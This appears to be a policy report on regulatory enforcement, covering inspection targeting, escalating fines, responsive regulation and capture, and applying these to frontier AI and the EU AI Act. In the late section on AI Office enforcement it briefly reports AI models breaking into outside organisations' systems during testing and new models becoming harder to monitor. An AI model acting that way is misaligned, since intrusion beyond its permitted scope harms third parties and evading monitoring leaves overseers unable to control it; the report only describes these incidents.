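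Inspections roughly doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose to make. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits.

The trial changed both the number of inspections and the way they were chosen, so Duflo and colleagues needed a model to separate the two effects. In their simulations, inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This factor of three comes from the model, while the small effect of extra inspections was measured in the trial. The regulator outperformed random selection despite having poor information about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo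 and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Kang and Silveira reached a similar conclusion about penalties for water pollution in California. Regulators there punished similar violations differently, and the differences mostly reflected each discharger's compliance costs rather than favouritism. Removing the regulators' discretion would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance among the dischargers whose violations do the most harm.

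In these studies, regulators relied on their broader judgement of each firm, not only its record. Texas's environmental regulator instead uses a formula, which scores each plant on its own compliance history and each owner on the history of all its plants. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) uses data on 7,379 plants from 2012 to 2020 to simulate a larger inspection budget, enough to raise the average plant's chance of inspection by 10 percentage points. The paper measures pollution by its social cost as the regulator appeared to value it. Among owners of several plants, targeting the extra inspections by each plant's own record lowered that cost by 55.3% compared with not targeting them by score, while targeting them by the owner's record lowered it by 76.2%.

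Leisten and Vreugdenhil also separated the two ways the owner's record could help. A violation at one plant might reveal that the same managers are careless elsewhere, and this information reduced the cost of pollution by 8.7%. An owner also has more reason to behave at each plant if a violation there could bring trouble at all of them, and this incentive reduced the cost by 67.5%. If this is right, a record helps mostly because firms know it will count against them. The incentive partly depends on the regulator's ability to commit to its policy in advance, but a regulator can use the information even without that ability.

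### How a fine on one firm affects the others

Firms also learn from what happens to their neighbours. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills using records from 1988 to 1996. Mills had to report their own discharges every month, so violations appear in the data whether or not an inspector came. The mills committed 423 violations but received only 24 fines. These averaged $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation, yet nearly 98% of mills complied in an average month. Harrington set out to explain this same puzzle of low fines and high compliance.

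Shimshack and Ward found that the statewide violation rate among mills fell by about two-thirds in the year after a fine, and that the other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Mill operators don't know how tough their regulator is, so they watch what it does.

Shimshack and Ward found that a fine had only a relatively small additional effect on the fined mill, beyond its effect on neighbouring mills. This is a little awkward for the theory of escalation, which predicts that the fined mill should respond more than its neighbours. Water regulators may not have treated repeat offenders much more harshly, or mills may have cared more about how strict the regulator was in general than about their own records.

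Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on compliance, and one more inspection had a much smaller effect than one more fine. But Hanna and Oliva (2010) found that American plants reduced their air emissions by 15% on average after a Clean Air Act inspection, and by more in industries where cutting pollution is usually cheap.

The two-thirds figure rests on 24 fines from eight of the 23 authorities in the sample, and regulators didn't impose them at random. If regulators tend to issue fines after an unusually bad spell, violations might have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward control for the state, the year and the season, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. Mills might also have hidden violations after seeing a neighbour punished. Shimshack and Ward compared the compliance that mills reported when an inspector was present with what they reported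 when none was, including after recent fines, and found no significant difference. Employees could also go to prison for lying on these reports, which is a much stronger deterrent than a fine on their employer.

Shimshack and Ward assume that a mill that sees several violations go unpunished may lower its estimate of the risk of being penalized. Leniency toward a cooperative firm may therefore weaken deterrence for all the others unless they understand what that firm did to earn it.

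### What carries over to frontier AI

The effect of a fine on other firms probably carries over best to AI. Every frontier developer would hear of a fine on another, and they know even less than the paper mills did about how their regulators will behave. An early fine could therefore change many developers' expectations of enforcement, though a fine under the American state laws would also remind them how small the penalties are.

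Texas's practice of scoring owners would also suit AI regulation. A developer might train its riskiest models in a subsidiary to protect the parent company's record, but it would gain much less by doing so if a violation in the subsidiary led to inspections of every model the parent owned.

A published high-risk status might be useful where the law caps fines, since customers and staff could penalize a developer in ways the state can't. But plants varied widely in how much they minded the label, and developers may too. A company that sells to banks and hospitals has more to lose from the label than one using investors' money to compete to build the most capable model.

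Other conditions behind these results are missing in AI. Paper mills measured their discharges against a numerical limit every month. There is no comparable measurement for frontier models, so a developer's compliance record might consist mostly of late reports and missing documents.

Plants in violation could also usually buy equipment that would bring them into compliance, because Clean Air Act standards mostly reflect what the best available technology can achieve. Of the high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, though, 49% returned to compliance, 26% became regular violators and 25% remained high priority violators. An AI developer can buy better security, but nobody sells a reliable method of making a model safe. Escalating penalties for an unsafe model might therefore leave a developer with no way to comply except to withhold the model. That may be the right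 outcome, but withholding a model costs far more than installing a filter on a chimney, and a developer would fight it much harder.

Polluters could also learn from experience how likely regulators were to act against them. The Clean Air Act data contain more than 200,000 plant-quarters with an inspection, and Blundell and colleagues assume that plants' expectations matched what regulators did. The handful of AI developers facing regulators with new powers have almost no enforcement history to learn from. They will have to judge by public statements and politics, and an escalation scheme may not influence them much until they have seen a regulator carry it out. Publishing the escalation formula in advance, including the conditions for returning to lighter treatment, would help.

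Finally, Gujarat's regulator had a rough idea of which factories were the worst. An AI regulator could inspect every developer, but its inspectors would still have to decide which models, safeguards and internal records to examine at each company. If they can't tell where the serious problems are likely to be, they could double their inspections and, as in Gujarat, see little change.

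## Whether persuasion before punishment works

The Clean Air Act estimates cover the effect of escalating fines once a plant is in violation, but not how a regulator should first approach a firm. Many inspectors believe that a friendly approach works best. In 1992, the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite turned this belief into a doctrine called responsive regulation. They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, escalate if persuasion fails, and relax once the firm cooperates.

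### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's options in a pyramid, which is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. In the version in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021), the lowest layer is advice, persuasion and education. The layers above it are, in ascending order, negotiation and settlement, warning letters and administrative penalties, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, and loss of the firm's licence. The regulator moves up only when the layer below has failed. When the firm becomes willing to cooperate, the regulator moves back down and forgives what happened before.

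The middle layers matter because firms don't believe disproportionate threats. A broadcasting regulator whose only sanction is taking a station off the air will hardly ever use it, and the stations know this. The middle layers also let regulators penalize stalling. A firm that can haggle for months without penalty will do so even when it intends to comply eventually.

The table below illustrates how the pyramid might apply to a frontier developer when a regulator doubts whether the developer tested a new model properly. It does not describe any regulator's actual procedure.

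| Step | What the regulator does | What makes it go further |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Asks the safety team how it tested the model and points out gaps | The developer refuses to talk, or promises results that never arrive |
| Formal request | Demands the test records by a fixed date | The answers are late, incomplete or misleading |
| Corrective order | Orders specific tests or safeguards, with a deadline | The deadline passes and the work isn't done |
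| Fine | Fines the developer, and fines it more if the delay continues | The developer pays and carries on |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model off the market until the work is done | |

A developer that ran the missing tests after the corrective order would return to informal dialogue for its next model. But each step takes time, and a developer that earns $100 million a month from the model profits from every month spent on the lower steps. Braithwaite describes starting at the bottom as a presumption, so a regulator could set it aside, and probably should if the model is already in use and the suspected danger is severe.

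### Two explanations for the same practice

The political scientist John Scholz had already reached a similar recommendation in 1984 by treating regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each gain by letting the other down but both lose if both do it. In Scholz's version, the firm chooses whether to comply or evade. The regulator chooses whether to be flexible, by accepting cheaper ways of meeting the law's purpose, or strict, by enforcing every detail. Suppose these are the firm's costs in each round (the numbers are invented):

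| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 | 200 |
| Firm evades | 40 | 150 |

In a single round, the firm saves money by evading, whatever the regulator does. The regulator likewise does better by enforcing strictly, whether or not the firm complies. As a result, the firm evades and the regulator enforces strictly. The firm then pays 150 instead of the 100 it would have paid if both had cooperated, and the regulator is also worse off.

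If the regulator and the firm expect to meet again, the regulator can play tit for tat, starting out flexible and then copying whatever the firm did in the previous round. A firm that evades once saves 60, but in the next round it faces a strict regulator and has to comply at a cost of 200 instead of 100 to regain flexible treatment. Evading once is not worthwhile if the firm values a cost in the next round at 60% or more of the same cost today. A firm that evades forever saves 60 once and then pays 50 extra in every later round, which is worthwhile only if that percentage is below about 55%.

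This result is more hopeful than Harrington's, in which the firm with the good record is the one that violates. The results differ because strict treatment here hurts even a firm that complies, so the firm wants to avoid it, and because the regulator notices every evasion. With a discount factor of 0.9, the firm would start evading if the regulator missed more than a third of its evasions.

Braithwaite arrived at tit for tat through interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and pharmaceutical companies. Nursing home managers often agreed to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. When asked why, they said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. The same managers also wanted to make money, and which motive prevailed could change from month to month. Braithwaite concluded that a regulator who begins with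 punishment insults people who were trying to behave well and gives them a reason to resist.

Some firms will exploit a regulator who only persuades. Chester Bowles, drawing on his experience at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the remaining 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat of punishment for the dishonest 5% was credible.

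Scholz, like Ayres and Braithwaite, recommends persuasion before punishment, but they disagree about why firms comply. Scholz thinks firms comply because it is cheaper in the long run, and that the regulator therefore loses nothing by making the threat obvious. Ayres and Braithwaite think that many firms comply partly because they believe they should, and that an obvious threat can weaken this belief, so they want the regulator to have severe penalties without emphasizing them.

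### Letters to 20,000 contractors

In *Sending a Message*, Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a regulator emphasizes the threat of punishment. They worked with the Environmental Protection Agency's regional office for California on a lead-paint rule that requires contractors who renovate homes, childcare facilities and preschools built before 1978 to hold a certificate. Contractors get the certificate by filling in an online form and confirming that they have trained staff. Only about 3% of the California contractors likely to need one had it. The agency was inspecting less than 0.5% of renovators a year nationwide and couldn't afford to inspect more.

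The researchers took 25,000 contractors without a current certificate and randomly assigned them to five groups of 5,000. One group received no letter. Another received a letter explaining the rule and how to comply, with a brief mention of possible penalties. The other three groups received a similar letter with an extra passage:

- The deterrent letter warned that the agency prioritises inspections of uncertified firms, and added: "Many of those inspected end up having to pay penalties."
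- The business letter pointed out that the retailer Home Depot hires only certified contractors for this work.
- The moral letter described what lead does to children and adults, and told contractors that the health of their community depended on them.

The agency posted the letters in January 2023, and the researchers counted new certificates over the next four months.

| Letter | All contractors | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed |
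|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Information | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Deterrent | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Moral | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Business | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

The deterrent letter produced the most certificates, 238 against 200 for the information letter. Its advantage came entirely from contractors who had never held a certificate. In that group, it produced about half again as many certifications as the information letter (127 against 85), a statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.01). Among contractors whose certificates had lapsed, the two letters' results did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.75). For both groups combined, the published counts give a *p*-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

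Most of the improvement came from receiving any letter. The information letter produced 189 more certificates than no letter, and adding a threat produced another 38. Three-quarters of the new certificates came within a month. Short and colleagues suggest that many contractors had assumed the agency didn't know they existed.

The friendlier letters did significantly worse than plain information, the business letter in both groups and the moral letter among contractors with lapsed certificates. Those contractors may have resented the suggestion that they were endangering children because their paperwork was out of date. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) offers a hypothesis that fits this result, that tit for tat is more likely to get the intended reaction when the regulator can keep the law in line with what firms consider right. An AI developer might accept a moral argument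 about securing a dangerous model but be irritated by one about a late form.

These results count against the idea that threats alienate well-meaning firms. The contractors with lapsed certificates had complied before, so they should have been the easiest to offend. Yet they responded to the threat as readily as they did to plain information. The results also suggest that appealing to people's better motives is harder than the theory implies.

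These results are much weaker evidence against the pyramid as a whole. Each contractor received a single letter about a simple certificate, whereas in responsive regulation each side reacts to what the other has done. Even the information letter mentioned penalties, so the experiment didn't test persuasion without a threat. A defender of the pyramid could also point out that a warning letter is already one of its lower layers. And a certificate doesn't show that a contractor later handled lead paint safely.

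The threat would probably work less well on a frontier developer. Many of the contractors were individuals or small businesses without lawyers, and the letter seems to have led them to overestimate the chance of an inspection. Short and colleagues warn that the effect may fade once contractors learn that inspections are rare. A frontier developer already knows regulators are watching it, and its lawyers can estimate how often those regulators act.

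### When a supportive tone lowers quality

A Dutch experiment is closer to what an AI regulator does when it asks a developer for information. About 7,000 financial intermediaries in the Netherlands must complete a long questionnaire for their regulator every year. In *The Tone from Above*, Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues (2018) varied the letters sent with it. The supportive letters were warm, offered help and stressed goals that the firm and the regulator shared. The others were strict and only told firms where to find information.

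Van Duin and colleagues registered their predictions before collecting the data, and expected the supportive letters to improve firms' answers. Instead, firms that received the letters gave lower-quality answers, judged by completeness, precision and whether they answered optional questions, except for firms with a long-term orientation, whose answers did not get worse. Support also increased how much firms with long horizons volunteered, but reduced it for firms with short ones.

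This agrees with Scholz's model, in which cooperation depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. It suggests that a regulator may struggle to win over a developer near the end of a race, though filling in a questionnaire carelessly is much less serious than hiding a dangerous test result.

### How often regulators follow the pyramid

Letter experiments can't show whether officials escalate and forgive as the theory prescribes. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) measured how firms perceived a regulator's reactions, and their own counter-reactions, throughout an investigation. They tested a tit-for-tat version of the theory and a version based on restorative justice, which relies on dialogue and repairing harm.

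They found little evidence that regulators practised tit for tat. Where it did occur, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed firms' behaviour, but none that it changed their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that the restorative version changed attitudes, but none that it changed behaviour. This is a reason for safety regulators to be wary of relying on good relationships alone, since a developer may come to like its regulator without taking more care.

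The study relied on what firms perceived, which may differ from what the regulator did. In *The Fels Effect*, a related study of Australia's competition and consumer regulator, Parker and Nielsen defend anonymous surveys as a way to learn what businesses think of a regulator without the posturing of political debate. Surveys seem fair for measuring attitudes, but firms may be less reliable about their own compliance. And if tit for tat was rare, the original study had few cases for testing whether it works.

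Braithwaite cites a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence research, by Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and Alper, as evidence that responsive regulation works. Such a review can compare types of intervention across many studies, and could support giving regulators several tools. But the pyramid is also a claim about the order in which to use them. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare regulators who persuade first with regulators who have the same powers but punish first, ideally by assigning firms randomly to each.

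Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found it difficult to escalate gradually from persuasion to punishment. Mascini suggests that the pyramid became popular partly because it gives officials a theoretical justification for the professional freedom they already want. An AI regulator that announces a responsive approach may likewise be describing its own discretion more than a plan to escalate.

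### When inspectors disagree about the right style

Escalation is hard partly because officials see the same firm differently. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, observed, interviewed and surveyed inspectors. They found that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases and faced obstacles to using the style they thought best. Firms also tended to experience inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. A developer may likewise see an informal question as coercive when it comes from an official who could fine it 3% of its turnover.

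Ayres and Braithwaite's partial answer is that an inspector playing tit for tat doesn't need to read motives. The inspector can start with persuasion every time and then respond to what the firm does. They argued that this sequence suited nursing homes that cared only about money, homes that cared mainly about residents and homes that mixed the two.

Persuasion before punishment works less well when officials disagree about what the firm did. If a developer submits a thin report on a model's dangerous capabilities, one official may see an honest first attempt and another stalling. But there are so few developers to supervise that the same small team could discuss every case and record its reasons.

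A firm's willingness to comply is also only part of the problem. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, argue that regulators should also consider how the firm operates and thinks. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the regulator offer expert advice to a firm that is willing to comply but doesn't know how, which helps little when the developer knows more than the regulator.

### When firms pretend to cooperate

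A developer can attend every meeting and answer politely without changing anything. If the regulator rewards politeness, the developer can easily use the persuasion stage to delay punishment.

The inspectors Braithwaite followed knew that managers sometimes feigned goodwill, and they used this to get repairs made. They would remark that everyone in the room wanted the best for the residents. No manager could disagree, and refusing a repair then became awkward. Braithwaite observed that managers often kept their promises to make repairs, sometimes because they had been persuaded and sometimes to improve their position at the next inspection.

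Friendly inspectors also learned things that hostile ones didn't. Directors of nursing and mine safety managers would take a friendly inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on a repair. Safety staff at an AI developer might use a regulator the same way, especially close to a release date. This is perhaps the best argument for a cooperative start in AI, because the regulator depends heavily on what insiders tell it.

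Persuasion helps only if the regulator checks afterwards. If a developer promises better security, the regulator should test that security before easing oversight, and should escalate if the promised work is missing, however well its meetings with the developer went. Scholz's model also requires checking, because the regulator in it copies what the firm did and ignores what it promised.

### When cooperation turns into capture

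Close relations can also change the regulator. Officials who deal with the same company for years may come to share its view of what is reasonable, or hope to work there. Economists call the result capture, meaning that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control.

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite had found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they regulated few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from the industry. This reluctance could reflect cooperation or capture, and the data don't distinguish between them. Frontier AI regulation already involves very few companies in one industry, and a regulator that needs technical staff will be tempted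 to recruit from those companies.

The traditional remedy is to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion. Rotation prevents cosy relationships, but it also ends the repeated contact that tit for tat depends on. At an AI regulator, rotation would also waste inspectors' scarce knowledge of how each developer works.

Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed bringing in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group. It would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and have the same right as the regulator to sue the firm. If the regulator became too friendly with the firm, the third party could expose it or go to court. Rival groups could compete for the role, so a captured group would risk losing it.

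Critics doubt that this is enough. Parker cites Tombs and Whyte, who argue that negotiating compliance tends to hide a real conflict between what businesses do and what the public needs. AI adds a practical difficulty, because an outside group can't judge a developer's security or its tests for dangerous capabilities without seeing information that could help an attacker. A few vetted outside evaluators could see it, but they might depend on developers for access or future work. Even so, a regulator could publish when and why it escalated or relaxed enforcement, which would let outsiders spot a developer that kept promising to improve but didn't.

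### When nobody believes in the top of the pyramid

Persuasion depends on the threat of severe penalties if it fails, and those penalties are hardest to use against the firms that matter most. If hospitals, banks and government departments all rely on a model, withdrawing it would hurt them as well as its developer. The developer can predict that ministers will hesitate, and may wait for them to back down.

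Regulators with weak powers sometimes bluff. Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors in the 1980s, when fines for pollution were trivial. The inspectors stressed the humiliation of appearing in court and acted as if punishment were inevitable. Bluffing can work for years on a farmer or a small factory, but it would be risky with a frontier developer, which can afford to test the threat in court.

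Braithwaite later suggested that a weak regulator should escalate by recruiting allies. The idea was meant for poor countries, whose governments struggle to punish powerful corporations, but it would also suit an American state with a $1 million fine. Parker describes how investors, rating agencies and consumer groups can add their own penalties once a violation becomes public. A published high-risk status would create the same kind of pressure. These allies are less dependable than a fine, though, because a customer that needs the best model may overlook the violation.

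A regulator with stronger powers could add steps just below full withdrawal, such as blocking one dangerous capability or denying access to new customers while existing ones keep theirs. These measures do less damage to bystanders, so a developer has more reason to believe that the regulator will use them. The regulator should also choose its first serious case carefully. If it tried to withdraw a model and then gave way, every developer would take its informal requests less seriously.

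## How AI rules already favour developers who cooperate

The European Union's AI rules favour cooperative developers. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must obey the AI Act, but it can choose how to show that it does. It can sign the code of practice and follow its commitments, or decline to sign and convince the AI Office by other means. The European Commission has said that it will supervise signatories and non-signatories differently.

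### What signatories get

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, but the safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies have to send the AI Office a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each such model. Independent outsiders should generally evaluate the model too.

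If a developer signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the AI Office will concentrate on checking whether it keeps to the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories should therefore have less paperwork and a better idea of what inspectors will ask.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider that doesn't sign the code should report how it intends to comply, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code and explaining the gaps. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it is doing. Signatories can expect "increased trust", and their commitments may count in their favour if the Commission fines them.

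Nobody has published how much more leniently signatories of the EU code of practice will be treated. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, but developers can't work out from the guidelines how much smaller the fines would be. Signing the code also doesn't guarantee compliance with the AI Act. Under the Act, only official European standards, once they exist, will create a legal presumption that a provider has met its obligations.

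### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The Commission's list later grew to 28 names. Eight small organisations have since disappeared from it and one has joined, so it now has 21. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed the whole code. Well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that it created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Kaplan also cited a petition from about 40 large businesses asking the EU to delay its AI rules.

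Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. In a public statement at the time, xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

Meta has since signed a different voluntary EU code, on marking AI-generated content (European Commission, 2026). xAI is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta therefore doesn't object to all of the EU's voluntary codes, but it still hasn't accepted the one that covers dangerous capabilities.

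### From a letter to a recall

The AI Office's powers resemble the enforcement pyramid, with questions at the bottom and removal from the market near the top. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets them out by article of the AI Act:

1. **Request for information (Article 91).** The AI Office demands documents or answers. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A false, incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine.
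2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office tests the model itself or appoints experts to do it. The developer has to give them access, and refusing is another ground for a fine.
3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can order the developer to meet a neglected obligation or reduce a risk. It usually holds a structured dialogue first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
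4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall (also Article 93).** The Commission can limit a model's availability in the EU or take it off the market.
5. **Fines (Article 101).** These can reach the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million.

The steps don't always follow this order, since a developer can be fined at the first step for lying. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle lose 30% of it, so a small company that refuses to cooperate risks a larger share of its turnover than a large one does.

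Even a developer that refused the code in 2025 could still cooperate late, by using the structured dialogue to negotiate commitments when an order was imminent. The Commission would have to consider those commitments in setting any fine. This makes refusing the code less risky, although commitments made at that stage are binding in a way that the code is not.

### A small office and a common format

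The AI Office has a practical reason to want signatures, because its safety staff is small. Stan reported that the evaluation unit has 36 people, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a broader count of 40 employees working on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain considered the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

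Signatories save the AI Office's small staff time by describing their safeguards under the same headings. An official can compare five reports on the same measures much faster than five separate explanations of why some other approach is just as good. The extra requests that non-signatories may face are therefore partly due to their safeguards being harder to assess, and would make sense even if the AI Office had no wish to punish anyone.

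Information in a common format can still be false. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and two other organisations point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, among other things. Without those checks, a small office that relies on the code may end up judging developers by how well they write rather than by whether their claims are true.

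### The first four months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the AI Office supervised developers mostly by talking to them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes this supervision as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This approach ended on 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers began, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information.

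Those requests covered two subjects, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety. The AI Office asked how they stop people or an AI system from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

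In Euractiv's report, based on an interview with Virkkunen, the figure of 30 or more recipients applies only to the copyright questions, so it doesn't show that there were 30 safety investigations. Some accounts give it as the total number of recipients.

The Commission next turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing that summer. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and mentioned the power to recall models. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Brussels had demanded information from both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews reporting that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient.

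| When (2026) | Who received questions | Subject | Reported reason for choosing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring | Less previous dialogue with the AI Office |
| Late August | More than 30 companies | Copyright and training data | No published summary of training data, or no reply to informal questions |
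| By October | OpenAI and Anthropic | How they contain and test their models | Summer incidents, and insufficient voluntary documents |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes to safeguards | More detail wanted |

Uuk notes that the November questions also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

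These cases may fail on a legal point. The AI Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. If the experts are right, the AI Office may have to accept whatever OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily offer for the riskiest stage of their work, and their goodwill will matter a great deal.

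### Did holdouts receive harsher treatment?

So far there is no good evidence that they did. The Commission hasn't named the companies it questioned in August, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta or xAI was among them. Euractiv asked Meta and four signatories whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

Developers on good terms with the AI Office seem to have had an easier start. Virkkunen said the safety questions had not gone to every provider because officials had already been in "very close dialogue" with some of them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, also reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. This is leniency for cooperation, but it depended on whether a company was talking to the regulator, which a company can do without signing anything.

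Many of the companies that sign the code probably also talk regularly with the AI Office, though. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed and that the AI Office has held technical dialogues with providers since 2025. Signatories also belong to a task force that the AI Office chairs. If the AI Office sends formal questions mainly to companies it rarely hears from, more of those questions will go to companies that haven't signed, even if it didn't choose them for that reason. Answering informal questions might have spared Meta the safety questions just as signing might have.

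For copyright, the AI Office wrote to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. Signatories could meet either criterion.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under the most pressure, had signed every chapter of the code, stayed in close contact with the Commission and volunteered documents. They may still become the subjects of the first formal investigations. Cooperation may have delayed formal action, since OpenAI disclosed its models' attack in July and the reports of formal requests date from October, but it did not prevent that action once the AI Office judged the answers inadequate. Supporters of responsive regulation would largely approve, because the Commission appears to have escalated in response to what the companies did and ignored their status as signatories.

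In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation over Grok, xAI's chatbot, under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the case concerns the social network X and manipulated sexual images on it. The Commission opened it months before it could enforce the AI Act's rules on models, so the case does not show that xAI was penalised for its partial refusal.

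Four months is a short time, and the AI Office may have begun with the most urgent matters. Just before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office was likely to start with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. The difference between signatories and non-signatories could become clearer once the Office moves on to routine supervision.

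### What a signature is worth

An example with invented figures shows which developers the code is likely to attract. Suppose a company has a turnover of €10 billion. Answering requests for information costs it €3 million a year in staff and lawyers if it doesn't sign the code, and €1 million if it does. Each year there is a 2% chance that the Commission fines it €100 million, less 20% if it has signed the code and kept its commitments.

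The documents the code requires cost €1 million a year. A careful developer already does the testing and security work described in them, so the documents are its only added cost. A careless developer would have to spend another €19 million a year on that work. It could instead sign, write the documents and skip the work, but it would then lose the 20% discount on any fine from the Commission.

| Choice | Yearly cost to a careful developer | Yearly cost to a careless developer |
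|---|---|---|
| Stay out | €5.0 million | €5.0 million |
| Sign and keep the commitments | €3.6 million | €22.6 million |
| Sign and skip the costly work | Nothing to skip | €4.0 million |

Both developers sign, but neither makes its models any safer. The careful developer saves €1.4 million for what it was already doing, and the careless one saves €1 million by producing documents. Most of the benefit comes from lighter paperwork, since the discount on the fine is worth only €400,000 a year.

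Now suppose the AI Office becomes better at checking signatories. Once the careless developer has more than a 3% chance of a fine for skipping the work, it is better off not signing. Customers and inspectors can then learn more from the list of signatories about who is careful, but the careless developer still hasn't done the work.

A developer does the safety work only if neglecting it is expensive whether or not the developer signs the commitments. With a fine of €100 million, the chance of punishment for missing safeguards would have to be about 21% a year, roughly ten times the original figure. The legal maximum fine of €300 million would lower this to about 7%, assuming that a developer that keeps its commitments faces no greater risk than before. Both percentages depend on inspectors finding missing safeguards, so signing helps mainly if the commitments give inspectors something specific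 to check.

The example leaves out some possible benefits of signing. Banks or governments might prefer to buy from signatories, and safety staff might win internal arguments more easily by pointing to a public commitment. But a commitment that delayed a flagship model by a month could easily cost more than all the savings in the table.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for oversight

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a much larger reward in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to set standards for AI developers and audit them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined and passed would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, a protection the EU's code does not offer.

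Under Ball's proposal, that protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private organisation could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. The government could revoke the licence of an organisation that overlooked violations.

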